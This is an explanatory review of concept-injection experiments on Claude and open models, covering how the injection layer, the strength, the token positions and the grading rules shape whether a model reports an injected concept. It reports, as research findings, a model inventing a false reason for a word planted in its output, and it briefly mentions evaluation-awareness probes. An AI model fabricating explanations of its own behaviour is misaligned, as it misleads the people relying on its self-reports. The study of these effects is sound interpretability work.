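# How the layer of injection affects whether a language model can report an injected concept

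## Adding a concept to a model's activations and asking about it

Concept injection tests what a language model can report about its own internal activity. A researcher adds a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as bread, to the model's computation while the model processes a question, and asks whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Some of the models occasionally reported the injection and named the concept correctly. Their success depended heavily on the layer where he added the pattern, and was highest about two-thirds of the way through the network.

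### The layers of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then processes that list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in a way that most research on injection assumes. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. Attention moves information between tokens, so a token's numbers can include information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each token's numbers separately.

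Both blocks add their results to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so at any layer it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an output mapping turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

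Injection works because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers receive only that total, with no record of which part came from where. A researcher can therefore add a vector by hand, and the later layers will process it as they would a contribution from an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream until some layer removes it, and they saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this. An added vector may remain until the last layer or be removed before then.

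### Concept vectors and the injection formula

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. To get one for bread, Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the answer begins. He does the same for 100 baseline words (desks, jackets, gondolas and so on), averages those recordings, and subtracts the average:

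$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} a_w$$

Here $a_{\text{bread}}$ is the recording for bread and $a_w$ is the recording for baseline word $w$. The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common, such as the fact that someone has asked for information and an answer comes next. What remains roughly represents bread. Lindsey warns that his vectors may also have unintended meanings for the model.

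The injection itself is one line of arithmetic:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $h$ is the residual stream the model computed at the injection layer, at one token position. The concept vector is $v$, and the injection strength $\alpha$ is a number that multiplies it. The sum $h' = h + \alpha v$ goes on to the next layer in place of $h$. With a toy stream of three numbers, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, a concept vector $v = (0.3, 0, -0.2)$ and a strength of 4, the next layer receives $(3.2, -1, -0.3)$. Real streams are longer, with 5,120 numbers per token in the open model OLMo 3 32B. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used this formula in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* when they repeated Lindsey's experiment in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

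Researchers had already used this operation, called activation steering, to change what a model does. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) checked their concept vectors by adding the cat vector and confirming that their model began to talk about cats unprompted. This side effect complicates a test of introspection, because a model with a bread vector added to its activations will tend to mention bread whether or not anything in it has detected the injection.

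### One trial with bread

Suppose the researcher has the bread vector and a model with 60 layers. In Lindsey's prompt, the user says he is an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply is scripted as "Ok". Then, under the label "Trial 1", the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

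In a control trial, the researcher adds nothing to the activations, so the model should answer that it detects no injected thought. The released Claude models that Lindsey tested made no false claims of detection in 100 trials.

In an injection trial, the wording of the prompt stays the same. Starting at the blank line before "Trial 1", the researcher adds $\alpha v_{\text{bread}}$ at one layer, for example layer 40, to that token and every later one, including the tokens of the model's answer. The trial succeeds if the model says that it detects an injected thought and that the thought seems to be about bread. The model might instead deny noticing anything and then mention warm loaves, in which case the report is wrong even though the vector has clearly changed the text. Lindsey saw this with "ocean", when the model flatly denied detecting anything but commented that the ocean remained calm.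 The model might also say it detects an injected thought but name the wrong concept, since it can detect an injection without identifying its content.

A single trial is weak evidence because the model chooses its words partly at random. But if the answers with and without the added vector differ consistently over many trials with the same prompt, the vector must be causing the difference.

### What an injection can still influence

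A transformer computes in one direction. Picture a grid with one column per token, in reading order, and one row per layer, with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell takes its input from the row directly below, in its own column and in the columns to its left. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this as

$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \quad \text{for } i \le j$$

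where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. A signal that enters at layer $k$ and token $t$ can therefore change only the layers above $k$, at token $t$ and at later tokens. The layers up to $k$ do what they would have done anyway, and so does every layer at the earlier tokens.

Information from a deep layer can reach a shallower one only through the tokens the model produces. Each new token enters the first layer at the next position, and all the layers there process it. Tirosh and colleagues point out that this route is narrow, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information ($\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$). A model can pass on a word such as "bread" this way, but not the contents of a deep layer.

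A longer text therefore gives the signal no extra layers to work with. Every time attention carries the signal to a later token, the signal also moves up a layer. A signal that starts at layer 40 of 60 has twenty layers left, however many tokens follow, unless it affects the words the model writes. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, tested the effect of this limit on a toy task. A model received 100 moves of a walker on a small grid and had to give the final position. An ordinary transformer scored 68%, while a variant that fed its higher layers' results back to the lower layers of later tokens scored 100%. Tirosh and colleagues cite a similar failure in ordinary language models, on questions that need one fact to look up another. Sometimes the first fact emerges at too late a layer for the remaining layers to look up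 the second. Biran and colleagues (2024) repaired up to 66% of those failures by copying the late result back into an earlier layer.

The limits below are for the hypothetical 60-layer model, which is close in depth to a real model, Google's 62-layer Gemma3-27B. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. The vector is added after the injection layer's own computation.

| Injection layer | Relative depth | Layers it cannot affect | Layers it can still affect |
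|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1–10 | 11–60 (fifty layers) |
| 40 | 67% | 1–40 | 41–60 (twenty layers) |
| 58 | 97% | 1–58 | 59 and 60 |

An injection at layer 10 is present during most of the model's processing of the question. With an injection at layer 40, the lower two-thirds of the network process the prompt exactly as in a control trial, and the added vector can interact with the result in the remaining twenty layers. An injection at layer 58 leaves only two layers and the output mapping, which may well be enough to raise the score of the word "bread". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, call it unsurprising that a model can name a concept injected late in the stack. They argue that reporting whether an injection has taken place is harder, because the model must determine whether its internal state fits the rest of the context. Two layers leave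 little room for that computation. Once the model has output "bread", all of its layers can process the word, but by then the model is working from its own output.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether information about an injected concept can reach later tokens through attention. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. A transformer stores some intermediate results for earlier tokens so that attention can use them later, and any trace of the injection had to come through that store. When the prompt also contained a document on how such traces might survive, the probability of a "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. With only the question, it was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The signal therefore reached the later tokens,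 but whether it affected the answer depended on the prompt.

An injected vector can leave a detectable trace at the point where a model answers, even when the model can't report the injection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the residual stream at the point where the answer begins. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In networks with random weights, a classifier could locate the injection 256 tokens later 21.5% of the time, against 10.9% without an injection, so the transformer architecture spreads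 such traces without any training. The model learned to use them in its answers during training, and the finished base model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time.

### Why researchers inject, and what would count as introspection

If researchers only ask a model what it is thinking about, they can't check the answer. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their inner lives, so they can produce fluent descriptions whether or not these match anything inside them. When researchers inject a concept, they know part of the model's true internal state and can compare the report with it. They can also remove the vector, or replace a "bread" vector with a "silver" one, and see whether the report changes too. However, the situation is artificial because concept injection does not occur in ordinary training or use, and Lindsey says it is unclear how his results carry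 over to natural conditions.

His test for introspective awareness has four criteria:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the causal path runs inside the model and does not pass through text that the model has already produced.
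- Metacognitive representation: the model has internally registered the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

A model can describe itself accurately by repeating what it learned in training, as it may do when it says it is a transformer. Internality is more contested. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) require only an accurate report with a causal link to the state. Song and colleagues (2025) object that a model could meet this definition by reading its own transcript and drawing conclusions that any outsider could draw. Lindsey agrees with the objection, and in his experiment a model that says "bread" before claiming to have detected a thought about bread does not pass.

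The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. Suppose the question leads a model to begin its answer with "I am thinking about", and the vector then makes the next word "bread". The sentence is accurate and grounded, and its cause was internal, but the model did not need to recognise anything before it produced the last word. Lindsey therefore asks whether there is an injected thought before asking what it is. The bread vector pushes the model towards words about bread, and "yes" is not one of them, so a correct "yes" seems to need a further step. Macar and colleagues report a similar argument from Morris and Plunkett (2025), who worry that an intervention may produce a true self-report by a path that bypasses the internal state. They regard the detection question as the strongest existing test against this, since the concept of bread has no direct connection with the concept of having undergone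 an injection. A vector that pushed the model towards "yes" on any question would still pass this test, so the experiments need control questions. The evidence for the fourth criterion remains indirect, and Lindsey states that he did not demonstrate a metacognitive representation directly.

The criteria and the model's architecture don't settle which injection layer should make a concept easiest to report. If only reach mattered, the lowest layers would work best, because an injection at layer 10 can influence everything that one at layer 40 can, plus the thirty layers in between. In Rubin and colleagues' sentence task the lowest layer did work best, but accuracy fell from 89.6% with injection at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6, which is hard to explain by the loss of six layers out of 64. In Claude the best layer was much higher. Moving the injection also changes the vector, since Lindsey records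 it at the same layer where he adds it, and the model may represent bread differently after ten layers of processing than after forty.

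## The first sweep, in Claude models

Lindsey first published his results in October 2025. He tested nine released Anthropic models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1, along with unreleased "helpful-only" variants. These variants start from the same pretrained networks as the released models, but their later training aims to stop them from refusing requests.

He began with examples whose prompts and injection strengths he chose because they worked well. In one, he made an "all caps" vector by subtracting Opus 4.1's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. When he injected this vector, the model reported an unexpected pattern and related it to loudness or shouting. These examples show that a correct report can happen but not how often. To measure that, he needed a sweep, which repeats the same test at many layers and strengths.

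### How the sweep ran

The hand-made pairs did not suit a sweep because two models may represent different concepts in response to the same prompt. Lindsey instead used the "Tell me about" method for 50 test words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy, denim and bread.

He tried layers spaced roughly evenly from the bottom of each network to the top. In each model, he ran 50 trials per layer at each injection strength (1, 2, 4 and 8), for a total of 200 trials per layer. Each trial used a concept vector drawn at random from the set of 50.

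Every trial used the same prompt as the bread example in a new conversation, so the model had no earlier trial to compare it with. He sampled 100 tokens of each answer from the probabilities the model computed.

### What counted as a success

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, and a successful answer had to meet two conditions. The first was coherence. An answer failed this condition if it was garbled, answered a different question, described invented surroundings, or denied that the model has mental states or can introspect.

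The other condition required the model to say that it noticed an injected thought and to identify the right concept or a close relative. The claim had to come before the concept or together with it, in line with the internality criterion. One answer from Opus 4.1 fails this rule. After a late injection of "amphitheaters", the model first denied detecting anything, then described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", stopped, and said that it did detect an injected thought after all.

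Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, contrasts the successful trials with the company's earlier "Golden Gate Claude" demonstration. Anthropic had added a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge to that model's activations, and the model talked about the bridge incessantly. It showed no sign of recognising this until it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly.

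The rule about order is important, but it leaves a gap because the grader's instructions accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the concept. This is close to the "I am thinking about" case that Lindsey wants his fourth criterion to exclude. Such answers may be rare among the successes, since the instructions also required a clear statement that the model had noticed an injected thought. Still, a successful trial is somewhat weaker evidence of prior recognition than the four criteria would suggest.

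### The curve for Opus 4.1

At strength 2, the introspection rate of Opus 4.1 peaked at about 20%, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Ten successes in 50 trials are far more than guessing would produce. Even a model that claimed detection every time and guessed from the list of test words would name the right one only about once in 50 trials. Opus 4.1 also made no false claims of detection in its 100 control trials, so its underlying false positive rate is unlikely to be much above 3%.

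The location of the peak is less certain than its existence. With 50 trials, a rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the data can't reliably separate a layer at 20% from a neighbour at 10%. He also tested each layer on a different random mix of words, which adds noise because some concepts are easier to detect than others. He tested only some of the layers, so the best one may lie between two that he tried. "About two-thirds" is therefore a fair description of a region of the network, but not of an exact layer.

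Injections in later layers failed in a distinctive way. The model sometimes mentioned the concept without any sign of recognising an injected thought, or recognised it only after saying the word, as with the amphitheaters. So a late injection could still affect what the model said even when the model no longer reported the injection.

Injection strength also mattered, though strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. When the injection was weak, the model usually denied noticing anything. Lindsey doubts that weakness explains all of these denials, because some concepts went unreported at strengths that were sufficient for others. At high strengths, the concept took over the answer. With "dust", the model claimed to perceive "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", and with "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, the text often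 became garbled. An introspection rate of zero at some layer can therefore mean either that the vector was too weak to have an effect or that it was so strong that it disrupted the answer.

In the other Claude models, the introspection rate typically peaked in the latter half of the network, though not always as sharply as in Opus 4.1. This broader range, rather than the two-thirds point, is the finding that holds across the family.

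### Two more tasks and a different best layer

Lindsey ran two more injection experiments with the same 50 concept vectors. In both, the model read a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and he injected an unrelated concept only on that sentence's tokens.

The first experiment tested whether a model can tell an injected thought from its input text. He asked the model what word it thought about when it read a sentence, and in a separate run he asked it to repeat the sentence. At intermediate strengths and within a certain range of layers, Opus 4.1 could name the injected concept and still copy the sentence word for word, so the vector did not act like extra text that made the model "read" bread in a sentence about a painting. All the models he tested did well above chance, which was 10% for the naming question because the grader matched each answer to one of ten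 words. The best layer in Opus 4.1 was the same as before.

In the second experiment, the researcher asked the model what word came to mind, wrote "bread" as the model's answer, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. In other trials, he added the bread vector to the sentence tokens while the model processed the conversation, so that the concept of bread was active before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 then tended to accept "bread" as intended and made up a reason, saying it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after a line about a crooked painting.

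To measure this, he counted how often the model disowned the word across 50 pairs of sentences and words. As one control, he injected the vector of a different word to check that the effect depended on the vector matching the planted word. As another, he injected the matching vector only during the later question of whether the answer had been an accident. This did not have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the planted word.

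| Task | Where the vector enters | What the model must do | Best layer in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thoughts | From just before "Trial 1" through the answer | Claim detection, then name the concept | About two-thirds |
| Thought and text | The tokens of a sentence | Name the concept, and repeat the sentence when asked | The same layer |
| Planted word | The tokens of a sentence before the word | Accept the word as intended | Slightly past the middle |

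Injection at the two-thirds layer did not work in the planted-word task, which is the main evidence against a single general mechanism. The thought-and-text task and the planted-word task used the same kind of prompt and the same vectors, injected at the same place in the text. If the model consulted a single record of its current thoughts for both tasks, the layer that worked best for the thought-and-text task should at least have worked for the planted-word task. Lindsey concludes that several narrow circuits, each serving a particular task, are a more ordinary explanation. Some of these circuits may reuse machinery that the model learned for other purposes.

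The planted-word task may need an earlier injection because computation flows only one way through the layers. To judge whether it meant to say "bread", the model has to compare that word with what it computed while reading the sentence. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) make this comparison. If those heads sit at 60% of the network's depth, a vector added at 55% reaches them and one added at 67% arrives too late. This would explain his result, but he did not locate the heads, so it remains a guess.

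Lindsey found that performance on the other two tasks peaks at the same layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, in both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. He takes this as a sign of common underlying mechanisms, but both tasks also require the model to name the concept. That layer may be where a concept vector is easiest to turn into the right word, in which case the shared peak would be weak evidence about how the model detects an injection.

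A fourth experiment involved no injection. The models were told to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as aquariums. Their activations lined up more closely with the vector for that word than when they were told not to think about it. This gap typically appeared in the latter half of the network and shrank towards the end. In Opus 4.1 the alignment had fallen to its baseline level by the final layer, but in the Claude 3 models it had not.

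Later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found unspoken concepts in a range of layers similar to the one where injection worked best in Opus 4.1. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. The results were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they became the next word of the output. The unspoken concepts appeared in the layers between, though finding them there does not explain how a model comes to report them.

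### Abstract, random and reversed vectors

The 50 test words are mostly concrete things. To see whether the kind of concept mattered, Lindsey made 50 vectors for each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it had some success in every category. A sweep with more abstract words might have given a higher peak. We don't know whether the peak would have stayed at the same layer, because he compared the categories only at the layer that had worked best.

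He also injected random vectors, which represent no particular concept. They had no effect until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 claimed to detect an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. These nine answers met an easier standard than the 20% for concept vectors, which also required the model to name the concept correctly. The reports therefore depend on the direction of the injected vector as well as its size.

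The results with reversed vectors complicate this. Lindsey multiplied concept vectors by −1 to push the residual stream away from a concept. At strength 4, this was about as effective as injecting the concepts themselves. The reverse of "bread" has no obvious meaning, and the words the model claimed to notice under reversed and random vectors, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern he could see. He suspects the model made them up. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald later found that the open models they tested could detect an injection without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words.

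Together these results fit one of Lindsey's suggestions, that the model can detect unusual activity, but only along certain directions. A concept vector and its reverse lie on the same line, while a random vector mostly points elsewhere. This does not explain why such a mechanism would exist, since training included no injections, but Lindsey supposes that it developed for some other purpose.

His warning about unintended meanings in the vectors applies to the whole sweep, and he recommends repeating the experiments with vectors obtained in other ways. If a method captures a concept well at some layers and badly at others, the curve will partly reflect vector quality.

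### How much the prompt matters

If the vector creates an urge to talk about bread, the original question gives the model a reason to say yes, because claiming an injected thought is the easiest way to bring bread up. To test this, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials, with answers much like the earlier ones. This is evidence that the urge to mention the concept does not fully explain the reports. In a separate control, the same vectors did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

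Leaving out the explanation of the experiment made a much larger difference. He asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with the injection at the best layer and strength 2. Affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. In one, with the amphitheaters vector injected, the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing". With so few successes, a sweep using this question would have produced an almost flat curve.

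Small changes to the prompt also mattered in the thought-and-text task, where removing "Answer immediately" substantially lowered the Opus models' results. Lindsey used only one or a few prompt templates per experiment and warns that the results probably depend on them. The 20% is therefore a rate for one prompt, and the height of the curve is weak evidence of how often the model could report an injection in other circumstances.

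### Differences among the Claude models

Lindsey scored each model by subtracting its false positive rate from its introspection rate at its best combination of layer and strength. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 scored highest. Among the rest, more capable models did not reliably do better. Unlike the released models, some helpful-only variants often claimed to detect a concept when he had injected nothing. In these false claims, the helpful-only Opus 4 most often named "apple" or "elephant".

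Subtracting the false positive rate from the success rate penalizes models that readily claim detection, because a success requires naming the right concept, while any claim of detection without a vector counts as a false positive. For example, suppose a model claims detection in 40% of trials, with or without a vector, and names the right concept in half of its claims when a vector is present. It would score 20 − 40 = −20 points, although it could hardly name so many concepts by luck. A score of zero or less therefore does not mean that the vector had no influence on the model's reports. This also applies to the base models, none of which scored above zero.

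Some older released models' reluctance to take part in introspective exercises distorts the comparison in the other direction. Any answer that denies having mental states fails under the grading rule, whatever the vector's effect. Helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had introspection rates well above their false positive rates. Later training can thus hide an ability that the pretrained network supports, and a low curve may reflect what the model is willing to say.

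Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, which Anthropic takes as a sign that introspective abilities may grow as models improve. The evidence for this is thin, because the two models are closely related and Lindsey notes that Claude models differ in many respects, which makes it hard to tell why their results differ.

Picking each model's best combination also overstates the weak models' introspection rates. If a model with a true rate of 5% at every layer and strength were tested at ten layers and four strengths, the best of the 40 combinations would typically show about six successes in 50 trials, or 12%, by chance alone. The chance that any of them would reach ten successes, as Opus 4.1 did, is below 1%. The lead of the two Opus models is therefore probably real, but the order of the models below them is much less certain, and so is the layer at which each of those weaker models peaked.

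## Choosing layers, strengths and token positions

Lindsey found the peak in Opus 4.1 using one particular set-up. He recorded each concept vector at the layer where he later added it, used the same few strengths at every layer, and kept injecting until the model finished its answer. Changing any of these choices can create, move or hide a peak, even if the model's ability to report an injection stays the same.

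### The extraction layer

Recording and injecting a vector at the same layer is common. Macar and colleagues did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, as did Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting the Disturbance*, a study of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trains small models to introspect, does the same. This makes sense because a vector recorded at layer 40, for example, is already in the form that concepts have at that layer.

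The drawback is that each step of the sweep changes both how well the vector captures the concept and what the rest of the network does with the vector. Suppose the bread vector captures its concept poorly at layer 10 and well at layer 40. The introspection rate would then rise between the two layers even if the network handled both injections equally well. Lindsey acknowledges this and says his curve reflects both where concepts are represented and how the model processes them.

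The problem is worse in the lowest layers because of where the researcher records the vector. Lindsey records it at the last token before the answer, which is the same token whether the request was about bread or gondolas. The residual stream at that token is also the same until attention carries information over from the word "bread". In the lowest layers, the subtraction is therefore likely to leave a short vector that contains little about bread. A low score there is weak evidence that the model can't report early injections.

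Hahami and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all the tokens of the prompt, including the word itself, and then scaling every vector to length 1. In one of their two main tasks, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2, against 10% for guessing, and fell to chance beyond layer 8. The recording method gave the low layers a fairer test, but it is probably not the main reason for this early peak, because the task doesn't require the model to identify the concept.

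A researcher could separate the two effects with a grid that varies the extraction layer $k$ and the injection layer $\ell$ independently:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \alpha\, v^{(k)}$$

The ordinary sweep covers only the diagonal of this grid, where $k = \ell$. If the introspection rate peaks at the same injection layer regardless of which layer the vector came from, the processing after injection explains the peak. If vectors from one extraction layer do best wherever they are added, the quality of the vector explains it. Vectors may also work only near the layer they came from, in which case high introspection rates would form a ridge along the diagonal.

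Failures to report a concept would be hard to interpret when its vector is injected at a different layer from the one it came from. The model may represent bread along different directions at layers 10 and 40, in which case a vector from layer 40 would carry little information about bread if injected at layer 10. The researcher would need to check that the vector still makes the model talk about bread when injected at the new layer. Vectors from different layers also differ in length, so they need to be rescaled before they are compared.

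This grid is a proposal that none of the studies above ran. Twelve extraction layers and twelve injection layers make 144 pairs, and testing each pair at four strengths, with 50 trials per strength, would take 28,800 trials. That is less than half the 61,575 injection trials Lederman and Mahowald ran on Qwen3-235B for their main sweep alone.

Work on a different question suggests that the layer where a classifier reads a direction best may not be one where adding that direction has much effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines whether open models internally distinguish a test from real use. Across 35 models, simple classifiers found this distinction most easily at a median relative depth of 0.46. But adding the same direction to the activations at a single layer hardly changed behaviour in the three models reported.

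### Injection strength

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so its norm (the length of the vector, written $\lVert h\rVert$) usually grows with depth. This matters because the attention and MLP blocks don't read the stream at its raw length. They first rescale it to a standard length, a step called normalisation. An added vector that is large next to the stream at layer 10 can therefore be a small correction at layer 50. A better measure than $\alpha$ is the relative disturbance:

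$$d = \frac{\alpha \lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The following numbers are illustrative and come from no real model. Take $\alpha = 4$ at both layers:

| | Length of concept vector, ‖v‖ | Length of stream, ‖h‖ | Relative disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 10 | 50 | 4 × 10 / 50 = 0.8 |
| Late layer | 40 | 400 | 4 × 40 / 400 = 0.4 |

The same strength disturbs the early layer twice as much. If the concept vector is at right angles to the stream, the early injection turns the stream by about 39 degrees and the late one by about 22. Matching the early disturbance at the late layer would require a strength of 8. A sweep at $\alpha = 4$ might show an early peak only because the late injection was too weak, or a late peak only because the early one garbled the answers.

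Scaling all vectors to length 1 makes this difference larger. In the example, the concept vector also grows with depth, which offsets part of the stream's growth. With unit vectors at $\alpha = 4$, the disturbance would fall eightfold, from 0.08 at the early layer to 0.01 at the late one, instead of twofold.

Hahami and colleagues injected unit vectors at equal strengths, so part of the decline they saw after the first few layers could come from the injection shrinking relative to the residual stream. They tried strengths from 2 to 20, and at layer 2 a strength of 5 was enough for 88%. For this shrinkage to explain the whole collapse, the stream would have to be roughly four times as long as at layer 2 by layer 11, the first layer they tested after layer 8. That is possible, and measuring the stream's length at each layer would settle it. They attribute the decline to how attention carries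 the signal and how later layers weaken it.

Relative disturbance makes layers easier to compare, but it does not predict which injections a model will report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the concept vectors for Gemma3-27B at layer 37 have an average length of 4,664, with a standard deviation of 982. The correlation between length and detection rate was slightly negative (−0.15), and it became slightly positive when the researchers controlled for the direction that best separated detected from undetected concepts. So at a fixed layer and strength, a vector's direction matters much more for detection than its length.

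A researcher can choose strengths that give the same relative disturbances at every layer, for example 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Another option is to match the effect on behaviour by finding the strength at each layer that makes the concept appear in, say, half of the model's answers to a neutral question. Neither method is perfect, since equal disturbances may do more damage at some layers than at others. But both are closer than a single value of $\alpha$ for all layers to what *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls a "calibrated stimulus".

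### Why one strength, or an average, can mislead

Even with calibrated strengths, the best strength may differ from layer to layer, so a sweep needs every combination of layer and strength. Here are two layers with invented introspection rates:

| Injection layer | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 12.5% | 40% |
| 40 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 15% | 17.5% | 25% |

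The rate peaks at layer 20 at strength 2 and at layer 40 at strength 4. Layer 40 also has the highest average across strengths, although the highest single rate in the table is at layer 20. Averaging favours layers that work over a wide range of strengths, and the result depends on which strengths the researcher included. If the sweep had left out strength 8 and added 1.5 and 2.5, layer 20 might well have had the highest average.

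Lederman and Mahowald average over strengths in their main curves, but they also publish the curve for each strength, so readers can see how the results vary with it. They tested Qwen at strengths from 3.5 to 6 and Llama 3.1 405B at strengths from 3 to 11. Llama needed higher strengths before it reported much, so a strength of 5 is not an equivalent treatment in the two models.

The Llama curves include only strengths 7 to 10. A strength qualified if it produced at least 5% coherent answers at every layer and a detection rate of at least 25% at its best layer. The second condition selects strengths by detection rate, which is what the sweep is supposed to measure. This is a reasonable way to find the range where injection has an effect, but it also partly explains the height of the averaged Llama curve.

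How researchers count garbled answers matters most at high strengths and in late layers. Lindsey counts them as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald exclude them. Suppose only 20% of the answers at some layer are coherent, and half of those claim detection. The detection rate is then 10% by Lindsey's method and 50% by Lederman and Mahowald's. Excluding garbled answers also shrinks the sample. With 821 concepts and 5% coherence, a point on the curve could be based on only about 41 answers.

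### Token positions

The researcher also has to choose which tokens receive the vector. This choice determines which of three routes the injection can take to reach the answer.

An injected vector for "bread" can affect the model's answer in three ways. If the vector is in the residual stream at the position where the model picks its next word, it can raise the score of "bread" directly, without attention. It can also change the results that the model stores for earlier tokens, which attention can read later. Finally, once the model has written "bread", that word can influence the rest of the answer.

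| Tokens that receive the vector | Direct push on the answer | Stored results | The model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Open at every word | Open | Open once the answer has begun |
| Prompt only | Closed, except for the first word if the vector covers the last token before it | Open | Open once the answer has begun |
| An earlier turn only | Closed | Open | Closed if the researcher fixes the earlier text and measures only the next word |

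Lindsey's main experiment doesn't rule out any of the three routes, though his scoring rule about the order in which the model claims detection and names the concept is meant to exclude successes that came through the model's own text. Lederman and Mahowald ran a second version on Qwen in which the injection stopped at the end of the user's message. Detection barely changed, but the model named the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.

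Changing the token positions can therefore change the curve. In the hypothetical 60-layer model, an injection at layer 58 that continues through the answer affects every word of the answer through layers 59 and 60. If the injection stops before the answer, the signal can reach the answer only through those two layers' attention to earlier tokens. With a late-layer injection, the model may name the concept often in the continuous version but rarely or never in the prompt-only version, and the peak may move towards earlier layers.

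Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use the most restrictive design, injecting only during an earlier exchange. However, they inject at layers 21 to 42 together, with strength 20 at each layer, on the grounds that middle layers process concepts. Later injections add to earlier ones, and we can't tell from the result which of the 22 layers mattered. A researcher would have to inject at one layer at a time to get a layer curve from this design.

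The number of injected tokens also matters. An injection on a short sentence covers perhaps ten tokens, while one that runs from "Trial 1" to the end of a 100-token answer covers well over a hundred. Lindsey raised his maximum strength from 8 to 16 for the two tasks in which he injected only on a sentence. Restricting the injection to a sentence did not seem to change the best layer in Opus 4.1, which was the same in the thought-and-text task as in the main experiment. But the two tasks also asked different questions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of either the question or the token positions.

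### Sampling error

The usual error estimate for a rate works badly with small samples, especially near zero. The Wilson interval is more reliable. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Ten successes in 50 trials, a success rate matching Lindsey's at his best layer, give an interval of about 11 to 33%. No successes in 50 trials still allow a true rate of up to 7%, so finding none at several neighboring layers doesn't prove that injection there never works. Lederman and Mahowald ran 821 trials at each combination of layer and strength. With that many trials, an observed rate of 20% would give an interval of about 17 to 23%.

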